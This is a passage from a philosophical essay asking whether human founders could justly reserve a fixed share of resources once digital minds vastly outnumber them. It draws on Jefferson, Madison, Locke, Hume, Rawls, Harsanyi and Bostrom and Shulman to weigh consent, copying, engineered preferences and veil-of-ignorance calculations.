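On a simple head count, the founders would have about 0.1% of the votes in year 23. They would have much more power if votes were weighted by what each voter had at stake. If the proposal were to abolish the reserve and divide everything equally, each human would lose about 1,000 times as much as each digital mind gained, but there would be about 1,000 digital minds for every human. The humans' total loss would equal the digital minds' total gain, so weighting votes by the resources at stake would give the two sides equal power, however many digital minds there were. That would still not entitle the founders to decide alone. Weighting votes by well-being instead could favour either side, depending on whether humans would starve and how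 much the resources would benefit digital minds.

Madison offers the founders a different reply, because he doubts that a majority has any natural right to bind a minority. He thinks majority rule rests on an agreement made for convenience, and that a constitution could require more than a simple majority. If so, the 13-year mark would have no special importance. But later minds had no more part in that agreement than in creating the reserve.

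Living founders can also obstruct change in ways that dead ones cannot. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, report Ludvig Beckman's argument that present governments do not really rule future people, because future people can repeal or modify the laws they inherit. Beckman's argument is less reassuring when the lawmakers are still in office and can vote against repeal. Schmidt and Barrett also cite Bryan Caplan's warning that life extension could help dictators cement their power for a very long time.

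Later minds can argue with living founders, who can then change their position, so Lechterman's complaint that the living cannot affect the dead in return no longer applies. This makes the founders' rule easier to accept only if they have left themselves free to give something up.

### Children, immigrants and earlier inhabitants

Almost everyone has been a newcomer among people who were there first. A woman who turns 18 finds laws that living people made without her, and land that living people already own. Bertram (2004), in *If the past is another country, how about a declaration of independence?*, quotes Otsuka's admission that Jefferson's scheme cannot cover people who have just reached adulthood. Yet few of us think she may ignore the law until the next constitutional vote. Bertram suggests that some readers will take problems like this as a reason to stop basing legitimacy on consent.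 At the least, arriving after living people have made the laws does not seem enough to free anyone from them.

Her position is tolerable partly because it does not last. She can vote straight away on the same terms as older citizens, including on how to tax their land, and as they die their houses, jobs and offices pass to younger people. A mind created later under an entrenched human reserve could not vote to change the reserve, and founders who never died would never hand anything on. The woman would be in a similar position if her country's older citizens had reserved a tenth of the land for themselves and would still hold it in a thousand years.

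The founders do better to compare later minds to immigrants, who also meet people who were there first and cannot demand a piece of their neighbours' land on arrival. But an immigrant usually had another country and chose to leave it, and once she becomes a citizen she can vote on property law. Later minds have no previous country, so they are more like the immigrant's daughter, born after the move. She would have a serious grievance if the law reserved a tenth of the country for the descendants of its first citizens.

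Some first-comers keep special rights after newcomers outnumber them, and many people think they should. In the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, the British Crown promised Māori chiefs continued possession of their lands, and New Zealand governments still pay compensation for breaches of the treaty. Humans in year 23, like the Māori, would be a small minority that was there first and has a way of life to lose. But in New Zealand the newcomers' own government made the promise, to people who were already living on the land. The founders of a human reserve would make a promise to themselves on behalf of minds that did not yet exist, mostly about places where no human has ever been.

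### What the first-comers may charge for

Arriving first can be a disadvantage as well as an advantage. The philosopher David Schmidtz denies that the first people to take land are the lucky ones, in a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2021). The settlers who founded Jamestown in 1607 helped begin the work of turning land into usable resources, and latecomers got most of the benefit. Digital minds created later would fit this pattern, since they would inherit what humans had built.

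Schmidtz's defence of first-comers has limits, however. John Locke held that anyone who takes land from nature must leave "enough and as good" for others, and Schmidtz notes in *The Institution of Property* that most theorists include people not yet born among those others. His defence also depends on first-comers having done something with what they took. Founders who declare that a tenth of all galaxies belongs to humans have not yet done anything with those galaxies.

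It is also unclear whether anyone can acquire a galaxy by declaring it theirs. Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation*, rejects Robert Nozick's claim that things come into the world with people already entitled to them. He asks why the first privatisation of what we need to live was not a theft of common property. Van der Vossen, in *Imposing Duties and Original Appropriation*, defends the Lockean view that individuals can create property rights on their own by appropriating things. *Does Initial Appropriation Create New Obligations?* defends an opposing argument, which many scholars find in Kant, that unilateral appropriation would give the taker a troubling power to impose duties on her moral equals. A permanent reserve is an extreme case of this problem, because every mind created afterwards would have a duty to keep off it. The Lockean defence is also little help to founders who have not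 yet appropriated anything.

Madison's test, which allows a charge for improvements but not for nature, is more exact because it depends on what the first-comers supplied. The founders can charge for the computers they built. But if the digital population doubles every year, the machines that ran the first million minds would make up only about a thousandth of total capacity after ten years. Whoever built the rest could charge for it, and digital minds would have done much of that work.

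Knowledge lasts longer than hardware, but the founders give up no more when a trillion minds use it than when a million do. Madison wanted the debts passed on to the living not to exceed the advances made to them, which suggests that the debt to the founders has a fixed total. Suppose everything the founders supplied was worth one year's income of the whole economy, that income stays constant, and the reserve gives humans a tenth of it every year. They would recover the full value in ten years, or in just over 14 with interest at 5%. If the reserve continued after that, humans would be collecting on a debt that later minds had already paid.

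Charging a mind for its own design is stranger. Parents spend a great deal on having and raising children, but cannot charge them for it. Firms that design digital minds do need some return, and Bostrom and Shulman think the law might have to restrict a mind from selling valuable intellectual property that it embodies, so that investors keep funding training. That need would justify paying the designers for a limited time, as a patent does, but not paying a permanent income to 8 billion people, most of whom designed nothing. Bostrom and Shulman add that successfully aligned AIs, whose aims fit with human interests, may deserve compensation for the great benefits they bring to others. If digital minds cure human diseases, a fair calculation of what the two groups owe each other would have to include that benefit.

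None of this means that later minds owe the founders anything for a galaxy that nobody has touched. If humans launch the probe that reaches it, later minds may owe them something for the probe. But living founders have a claim that dead ones lack, because on Jefferson's premise the earth belongs to the living. An equal share per head in year 23 would give humans about 0.1% of all untouched resources, nearly ten times what Policy C would give them and about a hundredth of the 10% reserve. That share would also shrink as more minds arrived.

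### Upheavals at digital speed

Humans have another reason to want a firm guarantee, and it does not depend on who built what. Bostrom and Shulman raise the danger that wars and expropriations at digital speed would happen too often for a human to survive them.

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of constitutions last more than 19 years, which is also Jefferson's figure. If digital societies ran 1,000 times faster than ours and replaced their constitutions just as often by their own clocks, half of the constitutions would be gone within about a week. A human who lived to 80 would live through some 4,200 such periods. If humans lost their property in one period out of a hundred, they would lose it about 42 times. For them to have a 90% chance of never losing it, the risk in each period could be no more than about one in 40,000. At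 that risk, a founder who lived for 1,000 years would have only about a 27% chance of keeping her property throughout.

A digital mind at that speed would see a new constitution about as often, in its own subjective time, as we do. The danger is to humans, who would live more slowly than the digital minds around them and would need extraordinary protection just to be as secure as they are now. This answers part of the complaint that a human reserve is a privilege no property owner has ever enjoyed.

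The calculation assumes that politics speeds up as much as thought does, which is doubtful. Minds on the same computers might finish an election or a coup in minutes. But anyone seizing farmland or a power station would still have to move machines at physical speeds, and a message to another star takes years however fast the sender thinks. Bostrom and Shulman also think that AI could make institutions stable enough to protect people from war and expropriation. A human life might therefore contain far fewer than 4,200 dangerous periods, though even a few dozen would be too many for most people.

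If the danger is real, later minds have a reason to leave some human property alone and not reopen the question whenever a new majority forms. Gosseries would call this a reason of stability. He thinks people may have good grounds to follow the amendment rules they inherit, but that the authority of earlier people is not one of them. Agmon goes further and argues that avoiding anarchy can justify governing people without their consent, even though the government remains illegitimate by the standard of consent. On that view, the founders might be justified in imposing a guarantee against starvation and violence on later minds who never agreed to it. The justification would come from what humans stood to lose, and would be just as good if the later minds had written the guarantee themselves.

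It would not cover a large fraction of all resources. If 8 billion people each used ten kilowatts of power, slightly more than an average American uses today, together they would use about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output. A tenth of the Sun's output is nearly 500 billion times as much.

The founders could reply that a bare minimum is fragile. People with nothing to spare cannot protect themselves or replace what they lose, and the founders might have underestimated what humans need. These are good reasons for a generous margin, but humans could have a thousand times as much power each and still use only about a five-billionth of the Sun's output. A much larger reserve might even make them less safe, because a tenth of everything is worth fighting over. The danger of upheaval therefore gives later minds a strong reason to treat a comfortable human minimum as settled, but hardly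 any reason to respect a claim to distant galaxies, since no human's food or safety depends on those.

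## Whether later minds could consent to the settlement

If later minds had agreed to the settlement, the founders could answer most of these objections, because those minds could hardly complain that someone else had imposed it on them. The agreement would have to be actual, since what minds would accept under imagined conditions is a separate matter. Nobody can offer terms to a mind before it exists, so the founders would have to find the agreement in the mind's later conduct, memories or design.

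### Staying as a form of agreement

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) starts from the premise that only a person's own consent can put him under someone else's authority. Locke argues that a man must keep his own promises but cannot bind his children by any compact, because a grown son is as free as his father was. To explain why a country's laws apply to people who never expressly agreed to them, he argues that anyone who owns land there, takes a lodging for a week or travels on the roads tacitly agrees to obey the laws while he does so.

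In Locke's account, a father can leave his son an estate on condition that the son joins the commonwealth, and the son may accept those terms or go without the land. The founders could try something similar by attaching the human reserve to the hardware they build, so that any mind running on it must accept the reserve. But unlike the heir, who can live without the estate, a digital mind that refused the hardware would stop running.

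Locke also limits tacit consent in ways that work against the founders. It lasts only as long as a person enjoys the property that gave rise to it. Someone who has consented only tacitly may sell that property and join another commonwealth, or start one in any part of the world that is still empty. A person who has expressly promised allegiance can hardly ever withdraw it, so the settlement would bind the founders, who signed it, more tightly than anyone else. Locke adds that obeying a country's laws, even for a lifetime, does not make a foreigner a member of it. Later minds who consented only tacitly would therefore have to respect the reserve without belonging to the society that made it. If the settlement divides up the whole accessible universe, they would also have no empty place in which to start their own commonwealth.

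Madison needed tacit consent for a different reason. He thought majority rule itself rested on an agreement that everyone had to join. Without tacit consent, a young adult would owe nothing to the majority's laws until she had expressly accepted majority rule, or until the whole society, now including her, had unanimously re-enacted every law. Neither was feasible in 1790. Re-enactment would be even less feasible with digital minds. In the earlier example, about 4.2 trillion minds start running in the year before year 23, or 133,000 a second, and no legislature could pass its laws again for each of them. But asking each mind for its consent would be easier, because a computer that can start a mind can also send it a question and store the reply. Madison inferred assent only where no positive dissent appeared, and if the founders could easily have asked the minds but chose not to, the minds'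 silence would be weak evidence of assent.

Hume had attacked the idea four decades before. He argued that staying somewhere can express consent only if the person believes the matter depends on his choice, and most people believe they owe allegiance by birth. A poor peasant also has no free choice to leave if he knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compared inferring consent from residence to saying that a man consents to the captain's authority by remaining on a ship, even though somebody carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he jumped off.

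Hume adds cases in which the ruler forbids people to leave. Under Tiberius, a Roman knight was treated as a criminal for trying to flee to the Parthians, and the old Muscovites banned travel on pain of death. Even if people left to settle an uninhabited region, their prince would still claim them as subjects, so Locke's empty places offer less of an escape than they seem to. The nightwatchman that the *AI 2040* supplement would put on every interstellar probe could enforce such a claim light years away.

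### Leaving when somebody else owns the hardware

A new digital mind resembles Hume's passenger, who was carried aboard a ship asleep, except that the mind had no earlier life. In some ways it could leave more easily than he could. Bostrom and Shulman think that a mind could survive a transfer from one computer to another, so emigration might take seconds and cost very little. But someone has to send the file and someone has to have a machine ready for it, and the owner of the mind's current hardware can refuse to send it. The owner may even have a respectable reason, since pirating a digital mind can, as Bostrom and Shulman observe, amount to kidnapping it. The law would therefore need to prevent such theft while still letting minds leave by choice.

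Moving also raises a difficulty because it usually means copying a file and then deleting the old version. If the old version keeps running, one mind has left but another with the same wish to leave remains, and its presence can hardly count as agreement. If the owner deletes the old version, some minds will think that leaving means dying.

Lack of money could also keep a later mind from leaving. In *If Uploads Come First*, an economist's early account of a society of brain emulations, Hanson (1994) suggests that a copy might start life owing the price of its own brain and body, and might still find life worth living while repaying the loan. If wages were near machine subsistence, such a mind would be like Hume's peasant, too poor to leave, but with a debt as well. Hanson also thinks emulations may be wary of travelling as data without strong cryptography, because pirates who intercepted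 a single copy might make millions more and torture them into working as slaves.

Legal rights would help with some of this. In the podcast episode *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (AXRP, 2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues for letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue people, because they would then be less likely to attack humanity. A digital mind with those rights could buy its own machine and turn down a landlord's terms. But it would still be subject to the settlement, much as a tenant who buys her flat still has to pay taxes.

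To leave the settlement itself, a mind would need a computer that the settlement does not govern. Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house a digital mind, including privately owned machines, because otherwise someone could secretly create, imprison or murder minds. That is a strong reason, with or without a human reserve. But the better such a system works, the less the founders can infer consent from the fact that no mind has left.

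Hume thought the truest case of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. A digital mind in storage could be in a similar position if someone woke her for an hour, explained the human reserve and offered her a job under it, and she could return to storage to wait for a better offer. Her acceptance would carry some weight as consent. It would carry more if some of the other offers came from places with no reserve, because a foreigner who finds the same law in every country does not choose that law by settling in one of them.

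### Promises that copies remember making

Suppose that all one million digital minds running on the day of the settlement sign it, and that their number then doubles every year only through copying. By year 23 there are about 8.4 million versions of each signatory, and every one remembers reading the terms and signing. Locke's rule that a father cannot bind his son does not settle whether the promise binds them, because a copy, unlike a son, begins with the signatory's own mind.

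There is a good case for holding copies of a signatory to the settlement. If a signatory moved to a new computer and the old version stopped, few people would think she had escaped her promise. It is hard to see why starting the same file on a second computer should release her. And if copying did cancel promises, a digital mind could get out of a debt by copying itself and deleting the original. Nobody would then lend to digital minds or give them long contracts, so they have their own reasons to want promises to bind copies.

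The philosopher Derek Parfit gives this view some support in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines that surgeons put each half of a man's brain into a different body, and two people wake up with his memories and character. They cannot both be him, since they are two people. But Parfit argues that the man's relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. If that includes whatever makes a promise binding over time, both of them must keep his promises. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest that related copies may share rights and responsibilities, because they can be closer to one another than a person is to herself at a distant age.

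Parfit also thinks that a commitment may weaken along with the psychological connections to the person who made it. After one calendar year, a copy running at a thousand times human speed would be a thousand subjective years from the signing. A founder who lived for a thousand years without copying herself would be just as far from it, so this doubt is about very old promises rather than copying.

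A more serious difficulty is that a copy may be bound by the settlement without getting anything in return. Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who agrees to be copied. The original keeps her paintings, her spouse and her job, and the copy starts from scratch. If the lawyer had signed the settlement in exchange for a secure share of the digital minds' 90%, and kept that share, her copy would have the duty while she had the benefit. Locke's treatment of estates suggests a fairer arrangement, in which a copy takes on the duty only if it also receives the benefit. Even then, if all the versions of her divided the share equally, each would have one part in 8.4 million of what she had when she judged the terms worth accepting.

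The founders can reply that the signatory knew about copying when she signed. The lawyer in Hanson's story agrees to be copied only if she thinks the copy's life would be worth having. But Hanson also points out that a few people with low requirements are enough to fill a whole trade, because they keep agreeing to be copied after everyone else has stopped. Bostrom and Shulman worry about the same process, in which one unusually compliant individual copies itself into an enormous exploited underclass because employers want compliance.

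Support for the settlement should be measured by counting signatures rather than minds that remember signing, because copying can inflate the second number. Suppose that only 1,000 of the original million digital minds sign, the other 999,000 refuse, and firms copy only the signers. By year 23, nearly every digital mind remembers signing, and the refusers make up about one in 8.4 million of the digital population. All the memories are accurate, but the digital minds who actually considered the question rejected the settlement by 999 to 1, and copying the signers added no further decisions.

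Even keeping count of which minds had consented might be hard. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that AIs can copy, split, merge and vanish, which makes it difficult to say which of them caused a harm. It would be equally difficult to say which of them made a promise. For example, if a mind that had agreed to the settlement merged with one that had refused, the resulting mind would remember both agreeing and refusing.

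It is less clear that a human founder's promise binds her later emulation. When she signs, she is one of the people for whom the settlement reserves a tenth of all resources. If she later becomes an emulation and the law still treats her as human, she keeps the benefit and has little to complain about. If the law does not, her emulation remembers agreeing to a rule that once favoured her and now excludes her. She might have considered that possibility when she signed, but people who vote themselves a privilege don't usually think much about losing it.

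Inherited consent covers only copies of people who signed, so it does not extend to newly designed minds. An AI trained on everything the founders wrote would know about the promise but would not have made it. Giving it a false memory of signing would not bind it, just as a false memory of borrowing money does not create a debt. If firms replace older minds whenever better ones can use the same hardware, as Shulman and Bostrom expect, the signatories' copies might be a small minority within a few years.

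### Minds built to agree

When designing new minds, the founders could also build them to support the reserve from the start. To protect humans once digital minds outnumber and outpace them, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds who have very good lives, want to preserve the arrangement, and would design their successors to want the same. They then ask whether there is something objectionable about engineering a mind's preferences to ensure its consent, even if the outcome is good.

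Shulman and Bostrom compare designing digital minds to accept the settlement with instilling respect for existing institutions in children. Parents and schools routinely teach this respect, and few people object. Genetically engineering an embryo to have it would be more controversial, partly because that would bypass the child's own mind. Shulman and Bostrom do not settle whether such design is acceptable, but they offer two reasons why digital minds may be different.

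A human child has a default, the genes she would have had if nobody had interfered, but a digital mind may not have one. Its programmers have to give it some objective, so they might as well choose one with good consequences. This answers the complaint that they should have left nature alone, but it does not show that they may choose whatever objective suits them. Similarly, parents who have to send their child to some school are not entitled to pick one that teaches her to hand over her wages.

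An engineered human might also suffer from inner conflict. She might feel guilty about disappointing her parents, or have deeper wishes that her engineered desire suppressed. Shulman and Bostrom think that makers could design a digital mind to be more unified, or add its concern for humans with a "light touch" that left it free to get on with its life. If that worked, it would spare the mind much misery. But contrary feelings are also how a person finds out that something is wrong with the terms she lives under, so the approval of a mind without them would be weaker evidence that its terms are acceptable.

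Bostrom and Shulman are more cautious in their later paper. They say that designing an AI to have specific motivations is not generally wrong, but that informed consent does not reliably protect even an AI as capable as a human adult if someone has engineered that consent. They advise against creating a mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. They also say that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either regulate their production or give up one person, one vote in its present form. Building a supermajority of minds to uphold the human reserve is a clear example. The settlement's founders would not accept a vote as an election if a company had built 10 trillion minds to support its own monopoly, and the same objection seems to apply to the founders' supermajority.

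Shulman and Bostrom cite the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas for the worry about engineered children. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), Habermas argues that a child can look back critically on her upbringing and answer her parents, but cannot answer a genetic programme they chose for her. He thinks this damages her sense of being the author of her own life and makes her and her designer unequal in a way neither can undo. Digital minds might be able to undo that inequality, because a mind that could edit its own preferences could remove the one its makers had installed. Founders who allowed this would largely meet Habermas's objection, but they would lose the reliability they had installed the preference to secure.

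### Self-respect and servitude

Philosophers have mostly discussed this kind of design in connection with servants. Petersen's *The ethics of robot servitude* defends designing robots that want to serve human ends, against a consensus that this would be a new form of slavery. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) disagree in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*. In one of their examples, a talking cow comes to a restaurant table, recommends its own rump and looks forward to becoming dinner. The diners' friends say eating this cow is better than eating an ordinary one because it consents. Schwitzgebel and Garza think the cow's makers wronged it by building a being that is the diners' equal but doesn't know that it is. They propose that any AI with human-like moral status should be designed to appreciate its own value properly.

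Unlike the cow, a mind that supports a human reserve could regard itself as every human's equal and still think that people who would otherwise starve should have enough to live on. Equal status is harder to reconcile with a settled conviction that a human should have 117 times as much as the mind itself. A mind with that conviction would need a reason, which might be that a human life costs more to sustain. If its only reason was that humans are humans, its makers would seem to have failed to give it self-respect.

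Schwitzgebel and Garza find the case of Sun Probe harder. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft whose first act is to dive into the Sun on a scientific mission, joyfully and believing that it has chosen freely. Second Probe has the same values and makes the same dive, but only after growing up with robot parents, going to robot school, meeting people who lived differently and eventually choosing to become a solar scientist. The two may be identical apart from their memories. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe is more fully responsible for its choice, and they conclude that an AI able to reflect on its values should have time and opportunity to change them. For this reason, they doubt that Douglas Adams's cow, which was bred to want to be eaten, can properly consent.

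Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, reaches a similar conclusion about AIs that want nothing except to serve. He objects that their desires all derive from someone else's. Such an AI wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room. He compares it to Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to entertain, although she, unlike the AI, has some wishes of her own. Bales argues that such an AI does not govern itself and that whoever made it that way showed a lack of respect for it, even if it enjoys its work, never does anything immoral and is free to leave.

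This objection applies to little of the founders' plan. Bales considers Labradors, which people bred to enjoy retrieving, and replies that they have plenty of desires unrelated to what humans want. A digital mind that wrote operas, quarrelled with its friends and also favoured the human reserve would be more like the Labrador than the servant. Bales accepts this on one of the two accounts of autonomy he discusses, the philosopher Alfred Mele's. On that account, makers compel a mind to have a desire if they implant one that it is practically unable to shed. But humans probably begin life with some desires they can't shed either, such as those for food and warmth, and can still be autonomous because they have many others. So ensuring that a mind serves humans to some extent doesn't necessarily impair its autonomy.

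The concession concerns the mind as a whole, but consent to the settlement is a single act. If support for the reserve is the one thing a mind cannot give up, it may be as free as anyone in choosing its friends, work and opinions, but not free on the only matter where the founders want to cite its consent. The design might still be justified as a safety measure, but that would not show that the mind had consented to the settlement.

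### When agreement counts as evidence

The founders need a way to tell agreement that supports their authority from agreement that merely results from their power. It matters most whether the mind would have rejected the terms if they had been bad. A weaker test asks only whether the mind could have come to reject the terms after reflection. Sun Probe would fail this test and Second Probe would pass, which seems right, but the test is too easy to pass. A mind whose opinions wander at random over a million subjective years could have come to reject anything, yet its approval would give the founders' authority very little support.

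Suppose that minds with open values would accept reasonable terms with a probability of 90% and unreasonable ones with a probability of 30%. An observer who initially gives the terms a 50% chance of being reasonable should raise that to 75% after one such mind accepts, and to 90% after a second mind of independent design also accepts. But if the makers built a mind to accept any terms with a probability of 99%, the observer should stay at 50% whether that mind accepts alone or along with 8 trillion copies.

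Human citizens do not fully meet this standard. Schools teach them to revere their constitutions, and Hume observed that people often obey a ruler because they already think he has a right to rule, so their obedience cannot be what gave him that right. But many people who went to patriotic schools become critics, and they are more likely to when the constitution is bad, so their support is still worth something.

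Makers could test a digital mind's consent by describing settlements that reserve 1%, 10%, 50% and 99% of all resources for humans, and one that reserves 10% for the shareholders of the company that built it. If the mind warmly supports all of them, it is not responding to the terms. Since a determined company could train its minds to approve of exactly 10%, it would be better to ask minds that haven't been trained to hold an opinion on the question and were brought up more like Second Probe. They would need to hear the humans' case for a reserve, including how badly humans could fare without one, and the case against it. They would also have to be able to refuse safely, because if the makers delete or retrain every mind that refuses, only those that agree will remain.

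Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that AIs free to change their values would be less useful and more dangerous to humans than AIs with fixed ones, so founders have good reason to hesitate before creating them in large numbers. But testing whether such minds would accept the settlement might need only a thousand of them, of several independent designs. Running at a thousand times human speed, they could spend 20 years growing up and arguing about the settlement in about a week. Their support would not amount to consent from the trillions of minds created later, but it would be evidence that the terms deserved consent. If most of them rejected reserving 10% for humans but accepted a smaller share, the founders would know that building minds to support 10% meant overriding a judgement they had reason to respect. The founders would have to run the test before mass production began, because afterwards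 they would have built nearly every mind they could ask to agree with the settlement.

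## What people would choose without knowing whether they will be human or digital

Founders who cannot get real consent from later minds can still argue that those minds would have agreed to the settlement under fair conditions. This is an appeal to hypothetical consent, the agreement people would give under stated conditions. Philosophers often use a veil of ignorance as the condition, where people choose the rules of a society without knowing which of its members they will be. Here, each chooser would not know whether she will be human or digital. She would have no selfish reason to favour either, so the founders could defend any reserve for humans she chose as more than human self-interest.

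### Equal chances or the worst position

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both used the veil of ignorance but disagreed about what people behind it would choose. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, supposes that the chooser has an equal chance, 1/*n*, of taking the place of each of a society's *n* members. She multiplies the well-being in each position by its probability, adds up the results and picks the society with the highest sum. Since every probability is 1/*n*, that sum is the members' average well-being.

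Rawls thought that the choosers had no basis for these probabilities. In a passage quoted in a Pomona College handout, he writes that there seem to be "no objective grounds" for assuming an equal chance of turning out to be anybody. His choosers use the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best. They therefore judge a society by its worst-off members and allow only inequalities that benefit those members.

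Harsanyi objects that under maximin, one bad outcome determines the choice, no matter how unlikely it is. Suppose a New Yorker has to choose between a dull job at home and an excellent one in Chicago, which she can reach in time only by plane. Under maximin she must refuse the Chicago job however safe flying is, because the worst that can happen if she accepts is a fatal crash. In his medical example, a doctor has one dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Under maximin the doctor must give the dose to the cancer patient, who would gain a few months, and let the other die. Rawls defends such results by saying that we must not treat the worse-off person merely as a means. Harsanyi replies that refusing someone a resource he never owned is not using him, and that if it were, the healthy patient could make the same complaint.

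Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, is slightly more sympathetic to Rawls. He accepts that assuming equal chances is questionable if the parties know too little to assign any probabilities, but he finds maximin completely implausible once they know the chances. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a rule that gives the worse off extra weight without giving them absolute priority. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* argues that her defence of this rule still needs a version of Harsanyi's equal-chances assumption, and that this assumption is untenable. So the founders have no agreed method to rely on.

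### What humans would get in year 23

In year 23 of the running example, there are 8 billion humans and about 8.4 trillion digital minds. If *N* humans hold a fraction *h* of the stock and *D* digital minds hold the rest, each human has *h*/*N* of the stock and each digital mind has (1 − *h*)/*D*.

Take Harsanyi's rule first, and suppose that well-being is logarithmic, so that each doubling of a mind's resources adds the same amount. The parties want the *h* that maximises

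*N* log(*h*/*N*) + *D* log((1 − *h*)/*D*).

Dividing this total by the number of minds gives an average, but the best *h* stays the same. Giving humans slightly more of the stock raises the first term at the rate *N*/*h* and lowers the second at the rate *D*/(1 − *h*). The total is highest when these rates are equal, which gives *h* = *N*/(*N* + *D*), or about 0.095%. This is the humans' fraction of the population, so every mind gets the same amount.

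The best *h* stays the same even if humans need more resources to stay alive. If a human needs 1,000 times as much as a digital mind to reach the same well-being, her well-being is log(*h*/*N*) minus a constant, and subtracting a constant does not move the maximum. The best *h* can, however, depend on how fast digital minds run. If the parties count well-being per subjective year, and a digital mind lives through 1,000 years to a human's one, the second term counts 1,000 times as much and the human share falls to about 0.0001%.

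Suppose that well-being is linear, so that twice the resources bring a mind twice the well-being. If the whole stock would produce *a* units of well-being in human hands and *b* in digital hands, the total is *ah* + *b*(1 − *h*), however many minds of each kind there are. Digital super-beneficiaries make *b* larger than *a*, so the best human share *h* is zero. A party who chose zero over the founders' 10% reserve would accept about one chance in 1,050 of being a human with nothing, in return for 11% more resources if she turns out to be digital.

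Rawls's rule points the other way if a human costs 1,000 times as much to sustain and the parties compare positions by resources relative to need. Whenever humans are worse off, moving resources to them improves the worst position, and whenever digital minds are worse off, moving resources back does. The best *h* therefore leaves the two equally well off:

(*h*/*N*)/1,000 = (1 − *h*)/*D*, so *h* = 1,000*N*/(1,000*N* + *D*).

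This comes to about 49%. Fewer than one mind in a thousand would hold nearly half of everything.

Small changes in the assumptions produce answers between these. In the third row below, a mind falls short of perfect well-being in proportion to its need divided by its resources, so poverty hurts more than it does on the logarithmic curve. The fourth row replaces the 1,000 with 120, the ratio in Shulman and Bostrom's energy example.

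| What the parties maximise | Human share in year 23 | Human share in year 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Average well-being, linear, with digital super-beneficiaries | 0 | 0 |
| Average well-being, logarithmic | 0.095% | 0.048% |
| Average well-being, with poverty hurting more, human need 1,000 times digital | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| The worst-off position, human need 120 times digital | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| The worst-off position, human need 1,000 times digital | 49% | 32% |

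The share in the fourth row is close to the founders' 10%, but only for a year. The veil stops the parties from favouring themselves, but the share they choose also depends on how quickly well-being levels off, how much more a human needs than a digital mind and how cautious the parties are. Every nonzero share in the table shrinks as digital minds multiply, so none of these rules supports reserving a constant fraction for humans.

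Even Rawls's rule need not favour humans. Mogensen's *The good news about just saving* notes that Rawls's parties seek the highest index of primary social goods, things such as income and rights that are useful whatever one wants from life. If the parties compare incomes without adjusting for need, the worst-off position is best when everybody has the same income, and the human share is again 0.095%.

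Harsanyi's rule is also hard to apply to digital minds. It requires the chooser to compare how well off she would be as different people, taking on each person's tastes. He thinks she can do this in principle because the same basic psychological laws govern all human beings. Those laws should also govern emulations, but perhaps not AIs of other designs. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the strength of a preference is meaningful only relative to the same agent's other preferences, so anyone comparing two agents has to add a common scale. Some scales give every agent an equal say, which mostly prevents a mind from becoming a super-beneficiary just by wanting things very strongly. A chooser who adopts such a scale has one less reason to set the human share at zero.

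The size of the stock determines how frightening the low figures are. A 0.095% share of all the power humanity uses today would give each human about two watts, while a human body runs on about a hundred. The same share of the Sun's whole output would give each human about 45 trillion watts, more than twice what all of humanity uses now. Rawls recommended maximin partly because other rules might leave some people in a position that nobody could accept. A sensible party might therefore insist on a comfortable minimum for every kind of mind and use something like Harsanyi's rule for the rest.

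### If everyone behind the veil belongs to one generation

So far the parties have been choosing for a single year, but the founders want a rule for all time. Rawls considered putting every generation behind the veil together but, according to *Justice and Future Generations*, thought this stretched fantasy too far. He instead assumed that the parties all belong to the same generation but don't know which one, and called this the "present time of entry" interpretation.

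This creates a problem about saving, because parties who care only about themselves would leave nothing to later people. Earlier generations have already saved or failed to save, and later ones can do nothing for them in return. Rawls therefore treats the parties as heads of families who care about the next generation or two. According to *Environmental Ethics*, he believed they would then adopt a just savings principle, which requires each generation to pass on a fair amount of capital and knowledge. Rawls did not think anyone could yet state the right rate of saving. But in a passage quoted in Seven Pillars Institute's *Just Savings Principle*, he has the parties ask how much they would save if all other generations followed the same criterion.

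People's concern for their own families gives digital minds little protection. *Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations* reports the philosopher Jane English's complaint that some people have no children to save for and some children have no one saving for them. A newly designed AI is like a child with no one saving for it. The heads of human families would also have a motive to enlarge the reserve, because their own descendants would live on it while other people's creations went without.

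Rawls's test is more useful to later minds. Suppose that every generation permanently reserved for its own kind a tenth of whatever its predecessors had left unreserved. After 22 generations, less than a tenth of the original stock would be free. Founders who would have resented finding nine-tenths of everything already taken should hesitate before taking a tenth themselves. They could answer that their rule is narrower and protects a group's share only if newer minds are about to outnumber the group and it cannot keep up. That is a fair answer, but early digital minds might soon be in the same position relative to faster and cheaper ones, and the founders would then have to let them claim a reserve too.

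The one-generation assumption also greatly affects the numbers. Suppose that the parties must choose a single fraction of resources to reserve for humans from year 0 to year 23, and that well-being is logarithmic. For any one year, the best fraction is the human share of the population. If the parties know that they all live in the same year but think each of the 24 years equally likely, the best fraction is the average of those 24 shares, which is 56% because nearly all minds are human for the first decade. If each party instead has an equal chance of being any mind in any of the years, the last years count most because they contain the most minds, and the best fraction is 1.1%. English's remedy was to let members of different generations choose together, which in this example would reduce the human reserve from 56% to 1.1%.

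### Existing minds, future minds and possible minds

Including later generations raises a further difficulty, because the settlement affects how many minds will exist. The more resources humans hold, the fewer are left to run digital minds. Parfit calls a decision that changes both who will exist and how many will exist a "different number choice". Before the parties can make such a choice, somebody has to specify which minds they might turn out to be.

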